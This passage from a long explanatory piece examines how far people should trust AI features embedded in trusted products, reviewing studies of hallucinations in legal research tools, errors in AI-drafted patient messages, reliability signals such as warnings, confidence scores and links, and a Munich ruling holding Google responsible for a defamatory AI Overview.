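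Between March and May 2024, the researchers pasted the questions into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database.

They graded the answers by hand and counted one as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its point. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations for its main points, counted as incomplete. Only a correct answer with valid citations counted as accurate. Another grader independently scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original verdicts 85.4% of the time.

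| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with 44% from Westlaw and 46% from Ask Practical Law AI. When incomplete answers are included, Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a full answer. Westlaw's long answers put it at a disadvantage, because a single false statement was enough to fail the whole answer.

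All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, to make its answers comparable with the others, and this may have led it to guess more often.

### How a real case can support a false answer

Like AI Overviews, the legal tools retrieve documents and have a language model write an answer from them, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The search relies largely on similar wording, so it can return a case from the wrong state or one that a higher court has overruled. Even when the search finds the right case, the model can misstate it, for example by presenting a defendant's argument as the court's decision.

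Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion, but the answer's description of the case implied that a third judge had. The researchers suspect that the search picked this case because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times.

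LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The Wilgarten answer met that promise only in the narrowest sense, that the citation led to a real case. A lawyer could easily take the promise to mean that the case supported the answer.

A legal database's own quality marks can make a wrong AI answer look reliable. In response to a pilot question, Lexis+ AI described a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. It cited a real case, which appeared with a positive symbol from Shepard's, the service Lexis uses to track whether later courts have rejected a case. The symbol was correct because the case was still good law, but the case had relied on the overturned standard. A lawyer who has depended on these symbols for years might take one as a sign that the AI's answer was right.

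Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study, warns that a real but irrelevant source could lead users to trust an answer too much. Dahn considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer a low risk, since a researcher who reads the cited case will notice it. The two disagree about how often lawyers will read the cited cases, and neither measured this. Magesh and colleagues tested the products but not their users, so the error rates they found can't show that lawyers trust the tools too much.

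Dahn also argues that even if only 1% of answers had errors, lawyers would still need to check every answer. By the arithmetic in the first section, that is true if an undetected error is more than 100 times as bad as spending the time to check an answer. If reading a cited case takes ten minutes, the error would have to be worse than losing about 17 hours of work, and a false statement of law in a court filing could easily be worse than that. Dahn's rule may be far too strict for a lawyer who only wants a first idea of where to look.

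### The companies' objections and later tests

The first version of the Stanford study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong tool, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), though it had refused them access to AI-Assisted Research three times. It then let them test AI-Assisted Research, which gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

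Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer. It also said the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never asked. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, but it also published a post headed *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*.

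The companies' figures and the study's could both be right. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose, and say their results do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved hallucination, and a 17% failure rate on hard questions is enough to show that it hadn't. The companies know what customers ask, but at the time they had published no benchmark results that a lawyer could examine.

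These error rates are too old to describe the current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. No independent test of either product's legal research seems to be public.

The main later evaluation, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered ChatGPT and three legal tools from smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their work, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for citing valid and relevant sources.

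Vals AI also had lawyers answer the questions without generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 74% to 78% for the four AI products. A lawyer who trusts one of these tools as much as a colleague's first draft may therefore not be overtrusting it. But all the products except ChatGPT did markedly worse on questions involving the laws of more than one place, so trust that tracked performance would be lower for those questions.

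Vals AI let companies withdraw from its benchmark of legal research tools before publication, so bad scores could have stayed private. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major company took part and then kept its results out of the report. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Lawyers who use the best-known databases therefore have the least public evidence for judging how far to trust the AI tools inside them.

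In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief is not enough to establish an error rate. Trust in Westlaw might make lawyers less likely to check AI output, but some lawyers also fail to check when no legal database is involved, and have filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

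### Planted errors in letters to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal connected to the hospital's record system. More than 100 health systems now use generative AI to help staff with these messages, sometimes through tools built into record systems such as Epic. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor edits and sends it.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages. In the simulation, 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a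 life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average, and only one caught all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A doctor can, for example, improve the tone of a message about a child's stomach bug without checking the diagnosis. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would therefore overestimate how much checking its doctors do.

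Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Four of the 18 drafts had serious errors, so the belief that they were safe is the clearer sign of overtrust. The doctors' general trust is harder to fault, because the other 14 drafts were sound.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. If so, doctors could miss a larger share of errors when fewer than four drafts in 18 are faulty. But they may take more care when a real child could be ill. The simulation also can't show how many doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies, because every doctor started from AI drafts.

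### Drafts and summaries in working hospitals

Health staff don't use most of the replies that AI drafts for real patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI drafts in their record system between October 2023 and August 2024, according to the system's logs. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other live trials, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use.

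However, low use is only weak evidence of distrust. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Many drafts may also have been accurate but too much trouble to edit. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts gave doctors more editing to do. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the researchers used 146,000 conversations with more than 10,000 patients to compare AI replies with what doctors would write. The AI's replies were often too long and left out follow-up questions.

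A better test of calibration is whether staff use the good drafts and discard the bad ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares used and discarded drafts across 1,570 real messages, using an AI system to find the errors. The 132 drafts that staff used had an average of 0.27 errors each, while the 1,438 they discarded had 0.69. Discarded drafts were more likely to use the wrong name in the greeting, include another patient's data or leave part of the question unanswered.

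Staff seem to have judged the drafts well, though they may simply have used them for easy questions, on which the AI made fewer errors. Some subtle clinical mistakes, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The simulation showed the same weakness, but the evidence here is thin. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, which is only one or two messages in 132 drafts.

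Record systems can also summarise a patient's chart, and the reader may not know what the summary should contain. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 doctors using such a feature. Most were positive, but the doctors commonly reported inaccuracies, more often missing or confusing information than invented information. In one case the AI described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate".

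Omissions may be even more common than the doctors' comments suggest, because an omission is hard to notice without reading the chart.

Some reliance on AI summaries may still be justified. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who didn't know whether AI or a doctor had written each one-line summary rated the AI's as more accurate, complete and useful.

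### How far expertise protects

The clearest figures on expertise come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

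| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so long experience helped almost only when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the falls don't measure only the harm from wrong suggestions.

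Experts catch errors much better when they can compare the text with something. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a dictated note can compare it with what the speaker said, but a doctor reading a draft about a child's stomach bug has to think of the alternative diagnosis unprompted, after the draft has offered a plausible one.

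The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions from a product they had never used before, so experts can rely too much on AI even when it isn't part of software they already trust. Biro's study did not compare the same draft inside and outside the record system. Its results may owe more to time pressure, or to having text already on the screen, than to trust in the system. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* lists lack of time and lack of training in fact-checking among the reasons clinicians miss errors in AI-written notes. A draft also saves time only if the doctor accepts most of it.

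In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye specialists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some replies from scratch, edited AI drafts of others directly, and told the AI how to revise the rest. The replies written from scratch provide the comparison needed to study the effect of ready-made text. The AI drafts were generally accurate, but the specialists sometimes accepted errors in them. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing directly but introduced new mistakes.

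In everyday use, an AI feature built into a patient-record system may deserve more trust than an outside chatbot because it can read the patient's notes. The emergency-department summaries, for example, tended to be better when the AI drew on relevant notes such as imaging reports. To isolate the record system's effect on trust, researchers would therefore have to give the AI the same access to the patient's chart inside and outside the system.

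## Signals that report how reliable the AI feature is

A doctor editing an AI draft and a searcher reading an AI Overview both have to guess how often the AI is wrong, and they may base the guess on the product around it. The obvious remedy is for the company to measure the AI feature's accuracy and show people the result. Someone who knew that accuracy would have no reason to judge the feature by the host product's record.

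The main experiments on reliability signals used chatbots, invented assistants or screenshots, and did not compare a trusted product with an unfamiliar one. They can show whether a signal helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not whether it would outweigh the effect of Google's name on trust.

### What a good signal could save

Companies can choose from several kinds of signal, but most look the same whether the AI's answer is right or wrong.

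| Signal | What the user learns | Differs between right and wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Any answer may be wrong | No |
| Separate name or voice | The feature is not the host product | No |
| Published accuracy by task | How often answers to this kind of request are wrong | Only between tasks |
| Confidence for each answer | How likely this answer is to be right | Yes, if the score is good |
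| Link to the exact passage | Where to check the answer | Only once the user reads the passage |

Suppose an AI feature gives 100 answers and 9 are wrong. As before, a missed error counts as a loss of 20, a check counts as a loss of 1, and a check always finds the error. Never checking loses 9 × 20 = 180, and checking everything loses 100. If the feature flags 16 answers as doubtful and 6 of them are wrong, someone who checks only those loses 16 on checks and 3 × 20 = 60 on the errors that weren't flagged, or 76 in total. Checking 16 answers at random would lose about 167 on average.

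Even a single figure for overall accuracy would help someone who checks nothing. A 9% chance of error is above the 5% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so seeing the figure should lead them to check everything, which lowers the total from 180 to 100. Accuracy by task could do nearly as well as the flags. If 60 of the answers come from an easy task with 2 errors and 40 from a hard task with 7, checking only the hard task brings the total to 80, with 40 for the checks and 2 × 20 for the missed errors.

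Flags have to be fairly good to be worth following. If they caught only 4 of the 9 errors, the other 5 would cost 100 by themselves, as much as checking everything. The cost of each error matters too. In the original example, 3 of the 84 unflagged answers are wrong (3.6%), so leaving them unchecked makes sense when an error costs 20. If an error cost 50, following the flags would cost 16 + 150 = 166, while checking everything would still cost 100. A company seldom knows what a mistake costs each user, which is a reason to display the chance of error and let users decide what to check.

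### Warnings and separate names

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with signs of two diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

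The title overstates the result. The odds ratio was 1.09, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice half the average weight found in earlier research on advice (0.15 against 0.30), so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because every case was deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject a bad answer.

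Warnings did better in a trial that mixed right and wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test, read advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. The advice was right about half the time. One group saw the advice unchanged, a second saw it with a closing reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with words highlighted where the model was uncertain. A fourth group read advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to infer the answer themselves.

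The table covers people whose first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

All three changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice. The two changes other than the reminder also made people less likely to follow right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. With the reminder, people followed right advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times in the unchanged version (p = 0.04).

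That result is weak evidence because its p-value was 0.04 and Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with the unchanged version's 12 times across the two tasks. In the other task, the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and none of the changes reliably improved the ratio. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day, whereas each participant in the study saw it four times.

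Other studies of warnings also found limited or unclear benefits. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 medical chatbot replies and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The replies also differed in other ways, so the disclaimers' own effect is unclear. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which warning people about AI as a source made them trust it less in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

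A separate name or voice should stop people judging the feature by the host's record, but it doesn't tell them how reliable the feature is. When the smart-home experiment used four voices, people judged each room separately but still underrated the three rooms that worked perfectly. A distinct name would be more useful beside an accuracy figure, because it would show users which component the figure describes.

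### What a calibrated confidence score is

A confidence score for each answer could guide checking more precisely. The score is *calibrated* if answers with a given score are right that often:

P(answer is right | score = s) = s

Of the answers marked 80%, for example, 80 in 100 should be right. To measure how far a score falls short, researchers sort the answers into bands by score and find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of answers:

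ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in band m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the band's average score, and accₘ is the share of its answers that are correct.

A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. If the feature in the example marked every answer 91%, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help users find the 9 wrong ones. The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error and AUC correspond roughly to Lee and See's calibration and resolution, but they describe the machine's confidence instead of the user's trust.

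Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across two experiments, 301 people judged how likely answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were to be right, using only the AI's explanations. The models' confidence scores, calculated from their internal probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The AUCs for people who read the ordinary explanations were only 0.59 to 0.60. Those explanations therefore gave readers very little of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

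In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted answers less when the explanation began with words such as "I am not sure". They trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's trust was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, their final answers were no more accurate, because they recognised more of the doubtful answers but had no better ones to replace them with. When people in these experiments overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of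 the same questions, so a confidence score is most useful to people who can check the AI's answers.

The flags in the 100-answer example separated right answers from wrong ones better than these models' scores do. Suppose the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.78. A cut-off that flagged only 10 right answers would catch about 4 of the 9 errors, at a total cost of about 114, so checking every answer would be better. The cut-off with the lowest total cost, about 78, would flag about half of the right answers and nearly 8 of the errors. That saves almost as much as the original flags, but users would see a warning on more than half of the answers and might stop taking it seriously.

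The models are old, and newer ones may produce better or worse scores, since calibration varied even among these three. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while the tested version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. A company would have to retest the score for each model and kind of task before displaying it.

Highlighting shows confidence for individual words, and its results are mixed. It prompted useful follow-up questions in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, but in Li and Aral's experiment it lowered trust mainly when the answer had only orange marks. Bo and colleagues highlighted words the model had given a low probability, but did not tell participants how they had chosen the words. A word can have a low probability just because the model could have phrased the sentence another way, so some of the highlighted words may have been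 harmless.

### What people make of "confidence"

The largest experiment on these signals, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), compared several of them on the same answers. Each of 5,151 American adults, all regular users of generative AI, saw one screenshot of a phone chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the conditions used a wrong answer. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, and the wrong starting dose was 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

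Some people saw the answer with no indicator. Others saw one of five:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with wording that sounded sure or unsure

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and the incorrect ones 3.63 on average. They could barely tell the two apart, and they rated even the incorrect answers as more accurate than not. The type of indicator explained only about 0.2% of the variation in these ratings, and no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

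The level of confidence an indicator expressed mattered slightly more. People rated answers 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Warren and colleagues had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right, yet the level changed ratings by 0.15 points, as much as whether the answer was right. A calibrated indicator would usually move ratings in the right direction, but probably not very far, and a miscalibrated one could mislead people as much as a calibrated one helps them.

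People rated the drug answers as less accurate than the others, whichever indicator they saw. Caution about medicine is sensible, but they were cautious about the correct dose as well as the wrong one.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer made a measurable difference. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned from an assistant's record only when they saw the correct answers.

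Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, and their comments suggest one reason the indicators had so little effect. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

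These differences could lead people to overtrust a calibrated score. Someone who reads "85%" as "already checked" will skip the check, even though a 15% chance of error is three times the break-even point in the example. The wording "In tests, 15 of 100 answers like this were wrong" would be harder to misread, although Warren and colleagues did not test it.

The experiment may understate what indicators can do. Participants couldn't click on anything and had no decision to make. Each saw only one answer, so nobody could learn from experience that low-confidence answers were wrong more often. Several of the researchers were working at Meta, which makes its own chatbot, though the small effects they reported do little to promote the indicators.

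### Links and exact passages

Links help a reader check an answer more than confidence scores do, if the reader opens them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer yes-or-no and either-or questions with an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

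| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a good signal should. Explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When shown an explanation and links together, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when shown neither. Most embedded AI features show both, so their users may seldom get the benefit of links alone.

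Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened one on only about a quarter of the occasions when links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Most people who opened a link in these cases still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

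Part of the trouble may be that readers given a link to a whole page have to find the relevant sentence themselves. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred to see an excerpt from the source beside the claim it was meant to support. Showing the exact passage could save more effort than flags do, because it makes every check easier. If a check took 0.3 units of effort instead of 1, the total for checking all 100 answers in the example would be 30, far less than the 76 for following the flags.

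That calculation assumes that the passage exposes every error. It would have exposed the wrong river in the Goldsboro overview, because the cited page was right, but it would not expose a mistake in the page itself or an important omission from the answer. If the passages revealed 6 of the 9 errors, the total would be 30 + 60 = 90. Excerpts are also safer if the company copies them directly from the page, because a model that writes out the quotation itself can misquote the page.

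Contradictions within an answer can also be an unintended sign that it is unreliable. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, which could help because most people missed or ignored them.

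### Whether published accuracy would work

Publishing the feature's accuracy on each task is the most direct form of the proposal, because it lets people judge the feature by its own record instead of the host software's reputation. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately, across three kinds of task. A similar description, such as "Sarcastic comments are often labelled wrongly," could appear beside the button that starts the task.

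The figure would have to describe the embedded AI feature, because the same model can behave differently from one product to another. While preparing their materials, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o included no sources when they asked their questions in ChatGPT with web browsing allowed, but included 5 to 10 per answer when they asked the same questions through the search engine Perplexity. Instructions and retrieval can also affect accuracy, so a benchmark score for the model can't replace a test of the finished feature.

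The figure would also have to be current. Suppose a company tests a feature, publishes an accuracy of 96%, and then changes the model, cutting accuracy to 91%. A user who believes the old figure will skip checks that are now worth making. The outdated figure has the same effect as the host's reputation in the first section, but with more authority because it was measured. Changing the retrieval or instructions could cause the same problem even if the model's name stays the same.

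Testing a feature this often takes many questions. With 100 test questions, a feature that is right 91% of the time could easily score anywhere from 85% to 97%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is above or below the 95% at which users can stop checking. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 89% to 93%. A company that wanted figures this precise for ten tasks would need about 10,000 graded answers after every important change. Language models could do much of the grading, as they did in the audits of AI Overviews, if people checked a sample of the grades.

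Choosing the questions may be harder than grading the answers. Google objected that Oumi's test did not reflect what people search for, and Thomson Reuters made a similar complaint about the Stanford questions. A company could address this by testing its AI feature on a random sample of real requests, with personal details removed. But if it chose the sample privately, outsiders could not tell whether it had left out hard requests.

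Even a correct figure for the AI feature's own accuracy may overstate how well people do when they use it. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which three language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Among 1,298 members of the public who did the same task, those helped by one of these models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual resources. An AI can do far better with a full description of the case than with only what a user thinks to mention. For tasks like this, a company should publish how often people using the feature reach the right conclusion.

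A single percentage can also hide what the user needs to know. In the voucher example, the labels became slightly more accurate after an update, while the count of complaints fell by a fifth. A more useful report would give the errors in each direction, such as 20 mislabelled in every 200 negative comments and 40 in every 800 positive ones. For a legal tool, the report would have to separate wrong answers from refusals, because otherwise a tool that rarely answered would look safe.

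### Why a company might not show the signal

Users don't necessarily like the signals that help them. In Bo and colleagues' study, people who saw uncertain words highlighted gave the AI lower ratings for accuracy and helpfulness than people who saw the advice unchanged. They also agreed less strongly that it had made them more confident. All three changes lowered the ratings for helpfulness, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would have dropped them all, including the reminder that seemed to improve people's decisions.

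Explanations create the opposite temptation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer nearly doubled people's rating of how well the answer was justified, from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7, and made them slightly more likely to accept it. Links raised the same rating to 3.90 but reduced agreement with the wrong answer, so a company could add links without making its product less popular.

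Warren and colleagues found that when people learned of an error, their trust fell further if the indicator had expressed high confidence. They therefore argue that cautious scores may be preferable. This result gives companies some reason to avoid overstating confidence, but the extra loss of trust occurs only when users discover the error.

Marketing can also undermine a warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also promotes the tool, and that describing the tool as reliable or vetted encourages people to treat its output as checked. An accuracy figure would be harder to contradict in an advertisement than a warning that mistakes are possible. The first company to publish one would still take a risk, because "91% correct" may look worse to a customer than a rival product with no published figure.

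A common requirement would remove that disadvantage, but a rule that makes companies disclose their use of AI doesn't necessarily make them disclose how accurate it is. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as Blanchard and colleagues describe it, requires that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. A label such as "AI Overview" serves that aim but gives no error rate.

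To help users judge how far to trust an AI feature, a disclosure standard would need to cover the feature's version, the date of the test, the kinds of task, how the company chose the questions, and the shares of requests answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered. It would also need a rule against withdrawing bad results, which Vals AI's legal benchmark lacked. Most users would never read all of that, but the product could show them the one line that applies to their task. A Spreadsheet could display a note beside a column of AI labels, such as "Sorting comments: 6 in 100 wrong when last tested, November 2026."

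## Courts and regulators on AI answers given under a company's name

Someone who reads an AI Overview and thinks "Google says so" assumes both that Google wrote the answer and that the answer is true. Judges in Germany have had to decide whether the answer counts as Google's own, and whether Google can avoid responsibility by pointing out that everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

### A publisher mistaken for a swindler

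In January 2026, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher's online shop. That search produced two AI overviews, six days apart, that began with "Yes". Together, they accused the business of luring customers into subscription traps, charging for services after phone calls that never took place, and changing its name to avoid being traced. Both ended with advice on how to respond.

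Google's AI confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about one of those other companies. The warning did not mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher with that company.

The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

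Google had argued that it was only a search engine, automatically displaying what other people had published. It said readers could see from the links that the information came from elsewhere, so it was not taking responsibility for that information and had to act only when told of an obvious violation. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users generally know they must check AI-generated information and not trust it blindly. Google also cited customers' complaints on review sites, but the judges found nothing in them about subscription traps or the other companies.

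### The reader the judges had in mind

German law treats a company that helps people find other people's content more leniently than one that adopts the content as its own. A company has adopted content if a reasonable average user, looking at everything on the page, would think the company was taking responsibility for it. The judges therefore had to consider how people understand an overview.

The court decided that the AI overviews were Google's own statements. The AI had answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and given advice. Above all, it had made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Only Google could influence the system, and it could have checked the text against the linked pages without contacting their authors. If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the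 false claims.

The judges rejected the argument that users could check the overview against its links, comparing the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts already hold publishers responsible for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article itself gives the truth, because some people read only the front page. An overview is also complete in itself. The judges saw nothing in it to suggest that the content might be unreliable, so users would ordinarily have no reason to check. They added that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and opened all the links, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

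The judges based their conclusion about what a company can expect of its readers on earlier cases, not on measurements of behaviour. Agarwal and Sen's field experiment is consistent with their conclusion, since most searches with a visible overview ended without a visit to an outside website. But a reader can be entitled to hold Google responsible for an answer and still be unwise to act on it without checking it.

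The judges also treated the accusation as Google's statement even if nobody at Google believed it. Google could claim some free-speech protection, but the judges gave it little weight because an algorithm had produced the accusation and it did not express any person's conviction. The ruling is therefore not a reason to assume that a company's staff have checked the statements made under its name.

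The judgment leaves open whether Google is responsible from the moment a false overview appears. The judges said Google's duty to check a statement might begin only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. They also refused two of the publisher's requests, one because the publisher had not shown that a claim about its working with a debt collector was false, and the other because the overviews did not contain the accusation, though readers might have inferred it.

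The order was interim, and Google was set to appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google repeated in its public response that "people can dig deeper and verify", as quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

### When an overview still counts as search

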